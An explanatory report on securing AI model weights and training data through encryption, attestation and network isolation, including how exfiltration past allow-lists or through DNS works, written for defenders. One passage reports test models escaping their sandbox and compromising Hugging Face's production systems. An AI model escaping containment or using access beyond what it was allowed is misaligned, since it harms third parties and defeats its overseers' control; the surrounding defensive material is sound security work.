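# Network isolation, storage encryption and attestation for AI training data and model weights: what can be proved and what the infrastructure operator must do

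## What is being protected, against whom, and with what tools?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A developer produces them by running a training program over a large collection of text, images or other records, usually on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the training data is also stored in files that can be copied. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of the place where it should stay. Encryption makes a stolen file unreadable without the key. Network isolation restricts where data can travel. Attestation gives a distant party signed evidence of which hardware and software a machine is using, so that the party can decide whether to trust the machine with anything valuable.

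### Datasets, checkpoints and weights

Language models train on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *storage for LLM training*, a technical reference page, estimates that a trillion tokens take up a few terabytes. Leading models train on tens of trillions, so a full text dataset takes up dozens of terabytes. Much of this data isn't secret. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American policy research organisation RAND, notes that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. The part worth stealing may be far smaller, such as clinical records or answers that paid experts wrote.

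The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Suppose a developer owns a model with 500 billion parameters and stores each as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so the weights total 1 TB. A second company owns a proprietary dataset of 20 GB, one-fiftieth the size of the weights, and the two agree to train the model further on it in a cluster they rent from a cloud provider. A measure that makes moving a terabyte slow and conspicuous does very little to protect the dataset, which fits on a memory stick.

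Training also leaves checkpoints behind. The machines in a training job work in lockstep, so one chip failure stalls all of them, as the storage-industry association SNIA (2026) explains. The training program therefore periodically saves its whole state to disk and restarts from the last save after a crash. Each checkpoint contains the weights at that point, the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight) and some bookkeeping. For a 70-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA gives about 130 GB of weights but 782 GB per checkpoint. At the same six-to-one ratio, one checkpoint of the 500-billion-parameter model would be about 6 TB. The rule of thumb in *storage for LLM training*, 16 bytes per parameter, gives 8 TB.

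Training produces many checkpoints. At one checkpoint every half hour, training NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model produces 1.13 petabytes of them a month. Lockwood, of the storage company VAST Data, analysed over 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production training jobs, an average of more than 2,000 per job. Operators presumably delete most of these files before long. But a late checkpoint contains nearly everything in the finished model, and a thief who takes one can also resume the training.

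More copies of the weights are made after training. RAND considers five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Backups create further copies. RAND lists less secure extra copies as an attack route, since strong protection for one copy does not protect another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that insecure backups can expose a model that is carefully protected while it runs. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* therefore advises keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices.

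A company can't revoke leaked weights the way it can change a leaked password, because the thief's copy works as well as the original and keeps working. To build an equivalent model from scratch, a rival needs the data, the algorithms and the computing time; RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only a description of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The thief can then use the model free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A leaked dataset is just as hard to recall, and if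 it contains personal records, the people in them are harmed too.

### Stored, moving and in use

Engineers describe data as "at rest" when it is in storage, "in transit" when it is crossing a network, and "in use" when a processor is working on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, gives these standard terms in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022).

| State | In the rented cluster | Usual protection | Who can still read the data |
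|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Weights, dataset and checkpoints on disk | Encryption and access controls | Anyone who can obtain or use the key |
| Moving | The same files on their way between storage and machines | Encrypted network protocols such as TLS | The machines at both ends |
| In use | Weights and training examples in memory | Traditionally none; a TEE where the hardware has one | Without a TEE, whoever controls the host |

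Protections for stored and moving data are routine, according to the *confidential computing* page of the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS). Data in use is harder to protect because a chip normally needs the decrypted numbers to multiply a model's weights with its inputs. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed that AI models need. The weights must therefore be decrypted in a machine at some point. On an ordinary rented machine, the cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, as the French cybersecurity agency notes in ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025).

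A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a machine whose memory the host's operating system and administrators are meant to be unable to read. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as an environment where outsiders cannot view or alter data while it is in use, or alter the code that runs there. In the processors ANSSI describes, the chip reads encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key that belongs to the current workload, and encrypts the results before writing them back. A confidential virtual machine is an entire virtual machine that runs this way; Intel sells the technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Models mostly run on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate chips, so the protected area has to extend to them.

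A TEE and protection for the disks and network links around it are each of little use without the other. Network isolation removes routes by which a copy of the data could leave, but it does not make the data harder to read.

### Who might take the files

The most familiar adversary is the outside intruder, who gets in through a stolen password or a software flaw. The flawed software need not run on the systems that hold the weights. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Insiders already have access, so they don't need a flaw. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk but disagreed sharply about the remedy. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the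 low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or infeasible.

Renting a cluster adds the cloud administrator, who works for the provider, to the list of possible attackers. An administrator can alter a workload before it starts and, on ordinary machines, read its memory while it runs. TEEs exist largely for this case. ANSSI nevertheless concludes that they are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers concerned about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a properly controlled physical environment. This conflicts less with the industry's position than it seems to, because the Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make such attacks not "economically or logically viable" and concedes that the calculation may differ for states and some academic institutions.

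Someone with physical access to the building can steal a disk, which encryption of stored data protects against well, or attach equipment to a running machine, which is harder to defend against. The Consortium says confidential computing should address simple physical attacks, such as listening in on the connection between processor and memory, but ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise. Researchers have used such attacks to extract signing keys. A customer should go by what the vendor promises rather than by the Consortium's position.

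A state intelligence service can combine all these methods and add its own, such as pressuring a chip maker to hand over keys. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a cross-industry task force's draft standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion.

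Another threat is malicious code inside the workload. It may arrive in a software library or training script, or the attack may come from the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them, and had compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. A TEE does not prevent such an attack, because it shields the workload from the host, and here the workload is the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as a form of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to them.

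### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss protecting model weights mostly use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The scale defines each security level (SL) by the kind of attacker a system can probably hold off.

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks.
- SL2: most professional attackers who act opportunistically and put moderate effort into any one target. Insiders are not covered.
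- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND suggests measures for each level. These include best-effort encryption of weights at SL1, confidential computing at SL4, and a completely isolated network for stored weights at SL5. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029, partly through a "Weight Enclave", an air-gapped subnetwork in a single building (a network zone, not a TEE).

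RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 specialists, merging their estimates into what it calls a conceptual "center of mass". The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5, with views ranging from the claim that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A statement that a data centre "meets SL4" is therefore much less certain than it sounds. RAND did find overwhelming agreement on the value of confidential computing, and the more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance among all their priorities for AI security. These two findings are not wholly independent, because Dan Lahav co-wrote both papers. He also co-founded Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which the 2026 paper discloses could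 profit from its recommendations.

The levels were designed for weights, which are stored in files that a developer can count and restrict access to. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the scheme to research ideas, which can leak in a brief conversation. A 20 GB dataset is also a file, but because it is small, the SL4 limits on how fast data may leave protect it much less than they protect weights.

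### A machine proves what it booted and receives a key

In the rented cluster example, the developer has stored the 1 TB of weights on the provider's disks in encrypted form and wants only one particular program to be able to decrypt them. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of its initial contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte. A hash recorded by hardware in this way is called a measurement. The measured code can then hash the next program before launching it, and that program can do the same for the one after. *RFC 9334*, an informational Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes this layered arrangement in general form.

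The processor signs the measurements with a key that stays inside the chip and that the manufacturer vouches for. The virtual machine sends this signed evidence to a verifier, a service that checks the signature and compares the measurements with its reference values, the measurements it accepts as good. This process is called attestation. If both checks pass, a key management service (KMS) releases the decryption key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights inside the TEE. Birkholz and colleagues describe a nearly identical use case, in which a manufacturer ships devices containing an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation, partly to stop the buyer from looking at the model.

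If a cloud administrator secretly alters the program to copy the weights elsewhere, the hash changes, the verifier rejects the evidence, and the key is not released. But if the copying routine was already in the program when the developer approved it, the hash matches and the key is released. Attestation establishes that the machine is running the approved code, but people have to read and test that code to find out whether it is safe.

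The developer in this example is the model owner and the second company is the data owner. The cloud provider is the infrastructure operator, the party that runs the building, hosts, network and storage; a developer with its own data centre fills that role itself. The key-release authority is whoever sets the reference values and the policy under which the KMS releases keys. Customers easily overlook this role. ANSSI observes that cloud customers often use their provider's own KMS, so they still have to trust the provider even with a TEE. The model owner and data owner may also want protection from each other, so each could insist on controlling the key to its own files. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner of a model that needs SL4 or above may want, from the start of training, to deny even its own staff direct access to the weights.

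## What does encrypting stored data and weights protect against?

If a developer encrypts its 1 TB of weights, a thief who copies the file also needs the key to read it. The developer can then concentrate on keeping the key secret, which is easier to guard because it is so much smaller than the file. The usual cipher for stored data is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), and an AES-256 key is only 32 bytes long. How much encryption helps depends on where the data is decrypted, because anyone who can read it after that point gets the plaintext, the readable original.

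### Disks, files and object stores

Disk encryption works at the lowest level. The drive or the operating system encrypts everything written to the disk and decrypts it when it is read, so programs work as before. *XTS mode revisited* (Brož and Sedláček, 2025) describes the simplest threat model as a "stolen device", where the thief gets one copy of the encrypted data and no access to the running machine. This model covers a drive that someone pulls out of a rack or sells without wiping, but not an intruder who has logged in to the machine.

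File encryption happens higher up, in the file system or in the program that saves the file. An object store is a network service that stores whole files and returns them to anyone who presents valid credentials. It can encrypt files after they arrive, or the customer can encrypt them before uploading.

| Where encryption happens | Thief it stops | Thief it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drive or operating system | Someone who takes a switched-off drive | Anyone with sufficient access to the running machine |
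| Object store, after upload | Someone who takes the provider's drives | Anyone with stolen credentials; a provider that can use the key |
| Customer's program, before upload | The storage administrator; an intruder in the storage service | Anyone who can obtain the key or read the decrypting machine's memory |

Encrypting before upload shuts out the cloud provider's storage staff only if the provider cannot also use the key.

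### Envelope encryption

Large storage systems usually use two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. For the weights file it works like this:

1. The program that saves the file obtains a new random key for this file alone, called the data key. It usually comes from the KMS.
2. The program encrypts the file with the data key.
3. The KMS encrypts the data key with a second key, the key-encryption key, which stays inside the KMS. This is called wrapping.
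4. The program stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted file and erases the unwrapped data key from its memory.
5. A machine that needs the file later sends the wrapped key to the KMS. If the policy allows it, the KMS unwraps the data key and returns it, and the machine decrypts the file itself.

The KMS therefore handles 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. To replace the key-encryption key, the developer rewraps the data keys and leaves the files alone. Rewrapping doesn't protect a file whose data key has been stolen. The developer has to encrypt that file again under a new data key, and any copy the thief has already taken stays readable. Destroying the key-encryption key, or losing it by accident, makes every file under it unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. NIST, the American standards institute, published a recommendation on wrapping methods in 2012, and its *PRE-DRAFT Call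 for Comments* (2026) announced plans to revise it.

The key-release authority sets the policy in step 5 and can require the machine to pass attestation before it gets the data key.

### AES-XTS and AES-GCM

AES on its own encrypts only 16 bytes. A "mode" is a method for applying it to longer data, and two modes matter most for stored files.

Most disk encryption uses XTS. The disk is divided into sectors, typically of 4,096 bytes, and each sector into 16-byte blocks. For each block, the software or drive uses one key to compute a value T from the sector number and the block's position in the sector. It combines T with the plaintext P, encrypts the result with AES under a second key, and combines T with the output to get the ciphertext C: C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where E is the AES encryption and ⊕ flips each bit of one number wherever the other has a 1. Identical plaintext blocks in different places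 on the disk therefore produce different ciphertext.

The encrypted data is exactly as long as the original, so an encrypted sector fits where the plain one did. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010), the NIST document that approves XTS, explains that XTS has no integrity check because its designers ruled out any expansion of the data, which left no room for a tag that would reveal tampering. If an attacker alters one encrypted block of a weights file, XTS decrypts it to 16 bytes of garbage, enough to replace eight 16-bit parameters, and reports no error.

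XTS also gives weaker protection against an attacker who can read the disk repeatedly. The same data in the same place always encrypts to the same bytes, so the attacker can compare two snapshots to see which blocks changed and, with write access, can put an old block back in its original place. Brož and Sedláček point out that encrypted disk images are often kept in cloud storage, where repeated access is a realistic threat.

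GCM adds the missing check. It derives a series of counter values from a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. AES encrypts the counter values, and GCM combines the results with the file to encrypt it. GCM then computes a tag, normally 16 bytes, over the encrypted data. If anyone has changed the data, the tag almost certainly fails to match, and decryption returns an error instead of plaintext.

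The weak point is the nonce. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), an earlier part of the same series, calls its uniqueness "almost as important as the secrecy of the key". If a nonce repeats even once, an attacker can probably work out the secret value used to compute the tags and forge new ones. An attacker who also knows the original plaintext, which is likely for a public dataset, can forge a file that decrypts to anything of the same length.

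### How much data one key can cover

GCM's 32-bit counter limits one call to 2³⁹ − 256 bits of data, just under 64 GiB (68.7 GB). The 1 TB weights file therefore needs at least 15 calls (1,000 ÷ 68.7 ≈ 14.6), a 6 TB checkpoint needs at least 88, and the 20 GB dataset fits into one. Programs normally cut files into much smaller pieces, because a program reading the file should not use any part of a piece before checking that piece's tag.

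Small pieces run into a second limit because many programs pick nonces at random, and with enough draws two will match. Dworkin requires the chance of a repeat to stay below 2⁻³², about one in four billion, and allows at most 2³² calls per key when nonces are random. For 96-bit nonces, the chance of a match among 2³² draws is about 2⁶⁴ ÷ 2⁹⁷, or 2⁻³³, which meets the requirement.

At 4 KiB per piece, 2³² calls cover 2⁴⁴ bytes, or 17.6 TB, so one key can encrypt about 17 copies of the weights. That may be enough for a finished model, but a training run that saves a 6 TB checkpoint every half hour would exhaust the key during the third checkpoint, ninety minutes in.

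There are several ways around this. Encrypting in 1 MiB pieces raises the total to 4.5 petabytes. Envelope encryption also helps because each checkpoint gets its own data key. Encrypting 1 TB in 4 KiB pieces uses only 6% of that key's allowance. A program can also count its nonces upwards instead of drawing them at random, and the 2³² limit then doesn't apply to 96-bit nonces. But the program must never lose count, even in a power cut, and two machines that share a key must never use the same number.

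The key-encryption key has the same problem if it wraps billions of data keys with random nonces. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its KMS avoids this by deriving a new key for every encryption from the long-term key and a 128-bit random number, which it stores with the result. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two workshops had called the limit a significant problem. It suggested a version of GCM with 256-bit blocks, which could allow 2⁶⁴ calls. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* invited comments on the details until July 2026.

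XTS is also getting data limits. Brož and Sedláček describe a draft of the underlying industry standard that caps the data encrypted under one pair of keys at between 1 TiB and 256 TiB. The cap addresses the risk that two blocks collide by accident. An attacker who can overwrite one of them could then plant chosen plaintext in the other. At 256 TiB the chance of a collision is about one in a trillion. They don't reject the cap, but they note that it doesn't help against someone who only steals the drive. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announced a draft that adopts the 2025 edition of the standard and includes limits on how much data a key may cover.

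### Readers, caches and backups

Encryption does not stop a thief who gains a permitted reader's access. If an intruder takes over the account of an engineer who is allowed to open the weights, the system accepts the request and decrypts the file as usual. The KMS may log the request, which helps investigators afterwards. For weights, it helps more to let only the training and serving programs use the data key, so that staff have no direct access.

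Decrypted copies are the other gap. Training machines often copy the dataset onto their own drives, because fetching it repeatedly over the network is slow. A training program may also save its checkpoint to a local drive and upload it later, so that the chips can resume training sooner. Unless the operator has encrypted those drives, both copies are plaintext. A crash dump, the file in which the operating system saves the contents of memory after a failure, is also plaintext on an unencrypted drive and may contain the weights. Backup software that runs under a permitted account reads the decrypted file, and its copy has only the protection that the backup system provides.

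Disk encryption on every machine is worthwhile mainly because it covers files that nobody remembered to encrypt, although it protects them only against someone who takes the drive. It also makes disposal easier, since an operator can destroy the drive's key instead of overwriting the whole disk.

### Old files that still pass the check

A valid GCM tag shows that someone with the key produced the data, but not that the data is current. Dworkin warns that GCM does not by itself stop an attacker from presenting old encrypted data again. For example, an intruder who can write to the developer's storage but has no keys could replace the current weights and their wrapped key with those from last month's checkpoint. Everything would decrypt without an error, and the developer would then serve a model from before its safety training. An old version of a dataset could bring back poisoned records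 that the owner had removed, or the records of a patient who has withdrawn consent.

Binding each piece to its place partly solves this. GCM can compute its tag over extra information that it leaves unencrypted, such as the sequence number or timestamp Dworkin suggests. If the developer includes the file name, version and piece number, an attacker can't shuffle pieces between files, but the reader still has to know which version to expect.

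A signed manifest covers the whole file. It lists a version number and a hash of every piece, and the developer signs the list with a private key. With 64 MiB pieces, the manifest for 1 TB has 14,902 hashes and is under 500 KB. A manifest suits weights and checkpoints, which a program writes once and then reads in full.

With 4 KiB pieces the list would grow to 7.8 GB, so an integrity tree works better. The program hashes every piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one 32-byte root remains. To check one of the 244 million pieces, a reader needs only 28 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. A program that changes a piece recomputes only the hashes above it.

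An attacker can still restore an old manifest along with the old file, because the old signature remains valid. They can do the same with an old tree if its root is stored on the same disk. To prevent rollback, the developer has to keep the latest version number or root somewhere the attacker can't rewind, such as a hardware counter or a log that only accepts additions.

### Why datasets are harder to protect

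Few programs need the weights, but many people and programs need the training data. Engineers filter it, remove duplicates and convert it into tokens, and annotators read samples to judge its quality. Most of these steps produce another copy. The tokenised copy is a list of numbers, but anyone with the tokeniser can turn it back into text, so it needs the same protection as the original.

Sharing makes this worse. If the company with the 20 GB dataset hires contractors to label it, it can split the data, encrypt each part under its own data key and give each contractor only the keys for the assigned parts, which limits what one careless contractor can lose. But once a contractor has decrypted a part, its safety depends on a contract and on the security of the contractor's laptop. The company can reduce the damage by replacing names and other sensitive values before sharing the data.

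The main government guidance here is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the American signals intelligence agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The agencies advise organisations to:

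- encrypt data at rest, in transit and during processing, with AES-256 as the de facto standard;
- use storage devices whose encryption modules meet the American standard FIPS 140-3;
- sign the original dataset, and have whoever makes a later change sign that revision, using signature methods that resist quantum computers;
- record changes in a signed, append-only database, check its certificate at the start of each training run and abort the run if the check fails;
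- erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.

Most of this advice is about tampering. The three risks the agencies examine in depth are the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift (the gradual change of real-world inputs). Theft is not among them. When an organisation permanently alters an item, for example by cropping an image, the agencies want it to store the result as a new entry. That makes poisoning easier to trace but leaves more copies that could be stolen.

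Signatures and encryption also can't repair data that was bad when it arrived. Some large image datasets are lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain controls what its links deliver. NSA and its partners estimate that poisoning one such dataset can cost as little as $60. They want the people who compile these lists to publish a hash of every item, so that anyone who downloads the items later can discard any that don't match.

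Attackers can also sometimes reconstruct training records from a model's outputs, so weights trained on clinical records may need the same protection as the records themselves.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

A thief who can't decrypt a file today can keep it in case decryption becomes possible, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". They worry mostly about large quantum computers, which don't exist yet but would break the public-key algorithms RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Later decryption is probably a greater risk for datasets than for weights, because a medical record stays sensitive for the patient's lifetime, while a leading model of 2026 will soon have better rivals.

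Against a quantum computer, the weak part is usually key delivery, since NSA and its partners consider AES-256 resistant to such attacks. A company that shares no secret with its contractor may wrap the data key with the contractor's public key. A machine that fetches a data key from a KMS does so over TLS, which uses public-key methods to agree on a key for the connection. An attacker who has the encrypted file and either the wrapped key or a recording of the connection needs to break only the public-key step to read the file.

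Post-quantum key wrapping replaces that step. With ML-KEM, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, the sender uses the recipient's public key to create a random secret and a message from which only the recipient can recover that secret. The sender then uses the secret to wrap the data key with AES. Many systems mix in a second secret from an older algorithm, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). A developer can rewrap its archives without re-encrypting them, but this does not change any old wrapped keys that a thief has already copied.

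AES itself was not broken in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack, found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, on a weakened version of AES-128 that scrambles each block in 7 rounds instead of the full 10. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing, about 650 billion billion times as many as there are in the 1 TB weights file. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the result as a small increment and ciphers like AES as robust, and says AI has far more room to make progress against public-key methods. The same model roughly halved the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No one's signed manifests depend on HAWK, which is still only a candidate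 standard.

ML-KEM also remains unbroken. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics behind it, one of which describes a new quantum attack. Martin reports that a review panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even at the lowest security level, and found no new attack that runs on conventional computers. The panel still advised organisations to use the highest level their systems support and to combine schemes based on different mathematics.

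The older public-key methods are in more doubt. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch to the same algorithm won't remove them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) reports that three days before the announcement, the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

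*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws are. Both companies have moved their switch to new security up to 2027, which is some evidence that the flaws are serious, since they had expected to switch several years from now (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The remedy they support replaces public-key algorithms but keeps AES, which suggests that the flaws are in the public-key algorithms. A developer that still wraps data keys with RSA or elliptic curves alone has good reason to change that now, starting with the datasets that will stay sensitive longest.

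## How does network isolation keep data from leaving?

Encryption stops protecting data once someone with permission to read it has decrypted it. Network isolation limits where the decrypted copy can go. In the rented cluster, a dishonest engineer or malicious code may be able to read the 1 TB of weights but still needs a way to get them out of the building.

Egress is traffic that leaves a protected area. North-south traffic moves between a data centre and the outside world, and east-west traffic moves between machines inside the data centre.

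### From software rules to no connection at all

The table lists the main kinds of separation, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Separation | Who enforces it | Whose compromise defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Software rules between programs | Cluster administrators, through software on each host | An administrator; an intruder who controls a host |
| Default-deny egress with an allow-list | Whoever runs the firewall or proxy | Anyone who can edit the list; anyone who can receive data at a listed destination |
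| Private endpoints | The cloud provider, as the customer configures them | The provider; the customer's network administrators |
| Rules in the hypervisor or network card | The infrastructure operator | The operator's administrators; an intruder who reaches the hypervisor or the card |
| Separate physical networks | The operator's technicians | Anyone who can plug in a cable; any machine attached to both networks |
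| Air gap | Whoever controls the room and the removable drives | Anyone who can carry a drive out or add a connection |
| One-way link | The hardware, once the operator has installed it correctly | Anyone who can rewire it or add a second link |

Segmentation by software rules divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. A typical rule names the source and destination addresses, the port number at each end and the protocol. VMware wrote such rules between all the components of an eight-GPU system that looks up documents to answer questions. An intruder in one component can connect only to the components that one normally works with. But software on the hosts applies these rules, so an intruder who gains full control of a host can switch off the rules applied there.

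Under default-deny egress, the firewall blocks every outbound connection except those to destinations on an allow-list. Some products also check which program is connecting. NVIDIA's *Prevent AI agent traffic reaching third party servers* describes a sandbox for AI agents in which every outbound connection goes through a proxy. The proxy checks the destination and the calling program against the declared policy, and blocks and logs any connection that doesn't match. The operator can therefore let the package installer reach a software site without letting every script do the same.

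A private endpoint gives one cloud resource, such as a storage account, an address inside the customer's network. Machines can then reach it without crossing the public internet. The public route stays open until a separate rule closes it.

All of these rules are more robust when the workload can't reach them. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can filter traffic after it leaves a virtual machine, so malicious code that controls the virtual machine can't change the filter. Some operators move the filter to a network card with its own processor, where it can keep working even if an intruder takes over the host. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of requirements for cloud partners, tells each provider to specify which technology enforces its rules and where it sits in the path of the traffic. Customers should ask for the same details, because "we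 filter all traffic" could describe any of the first four rows of the table.

Even for a confidential virtual machine, the host or its network card applies the egress rules, so a hostile operator could remove them. Removing them would not by itself release readable data, because the code inside the TEE would also have to send the data out. The firewall and the approved code therefore each protect against a failure of the other, but verifying remotely that the firewall exists is a separate problem.

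Separate switches and cables guard against configuration mistakes, because one wrong setting can join two virtual networks on a shared switch but can't join networks that have no physical connection. The usual weak point is a machine with a network card on each network.

An air gap removes the connection to outside networks. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that American government agencies can already run and train NVIDIA's Nemotron models on isolated systems and keep the resulting weights. The original Nemotron weights are public, so the air gap protects the agencies' data and any models they train on it.

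An isolated site still has to bring in files from outside. DataRobot, an AI software company, gives a procedure for fully disconnected sites in which a technician downloads the software and model files on an internet-connected machine, packs them into archives and computes a hash of each. The technician then carries them into the secure zone on an encrypted drive and imports them. DataRobot treats signing the hashes as optional, but a site facing a serious attacker should require it, because anyone who can swap the files on the drive can also swap an unsigned list of hashes.

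A one-way link, or data diode, replaces the courier. A common design is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no software setting can reverse the flow. A diode that points inward lets a developer bring in training data while nothing returns along that link. A diode that points outward suits a power plant that must publish readings without accepting commands, but it would not stop model weights from leaving. If data must flow both ways, organisations use a data guard, which C4ISRNET's *Defensive cyber operation enclaves can support secure sharing of data* (2022) describes as a device that automates transfers between networks at different classification levels. A guard checks what passes, so its protection depends on how good the checks are.

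Neither an air gap nor an inward diode is clearly stronger. The diode leaves a permanent channel through which malicious files can enter, while with an air gap, a drive that someone carries in can also carry data out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) warns against relying on an appliance or diode alone, and says other common parts of such systems include content filtering, insider threat detection and audit logs.

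### How an allow-list can leak

Firewalls are often inadequate against insiders and stolen credentials, according to Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST published for comment in July 2026. One reason is that an insider can send data to a destination the firewall permits.

Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention* describes how a malicious employee could get a company's 20 GB dataset past its firewall. Azure Machine Learning rents out machines for training models, and those machines need outbound access to Azure's storage service. The customer's firewall therefore allows connections to a "service tag", a label for all of a service's addresses in a region. Those addresses also serve other customers' storage accounts, so the employee can open a personal account and upload the dataset to it. A firewall that checks only addresses and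 ports won't block the upload, because the traffic goes to the approved service.

Microsoft considers a destination safe if an attacker can't write to it. It counts its sign-in service, its resource manager, Azure Machine Learning and its own container registry as safe, but not storage or Azure Front Door, which many websites use to deliver their content.

Microsoft addresses the storage problem with a service endpoint policy, which filters traffic by storage account instead of by address. The customer lists its workspace's default storage account and an alias for the Microsoft-managed accounts the machines need at startup. The policy then blocks traffic to the employee's personal account. For Front Door, Microsoft replaces the broad tag with two named domains. It also requires the workspace's storage account to connect through a private endpoint.

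These steps don't protect the approved account itself. An employee who is allowed to write to that account from the cluster and read it from a laptop at home can still take the data by copying it to the account and then downloading it. The company has to restrict who can read the account and from where, and the cluster's firewall can't do that.

Data can still leave an isolated network through DNS, the system that turns domain names into addresses, and this route is easy to miss. A program can encode small amounts of data in the names it looks up under an attacker's domain. An operator can prevent this by answering lookups only for approved names. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* includes DNS among its settings.

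### The exceptions a confidential workload needs

A confidential virtual machine can't run with no connections at all if it has to fetch its decryption key over the network. NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* sets out the permitted traffic for a model-serving program in a TEE. Inbound requests come only from an approved gateway, and broad outbound internet access is denied. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* adds the sources of reference data and the destination for logs. Together they give this list:

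| Destination | Purpose | How to narrow the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Checks the attestation evidence | Allow one named service |
| Key service | Releases the decryption key | Allow one named service |
| Image registry or object store | Supplies the program and the encrypted weights | Use a private copy that the workload can only read |
| NVIDIA's reference data | Supplies expected GPU measurements and certificate status | Keep a local cache |
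| Log collector | Receives attestation logs from the key service | Leave out prompts and outputs |
| Licensing or telemetry | Reports usage to the model's owner | Allow only if the contract does |

The advice to use a private copy of the registry follows from the Azure case. If the workload is allowed to connect to a public registry, an attacker with an account there can upload data to it, regardless of the credentials the customer gave the workload.

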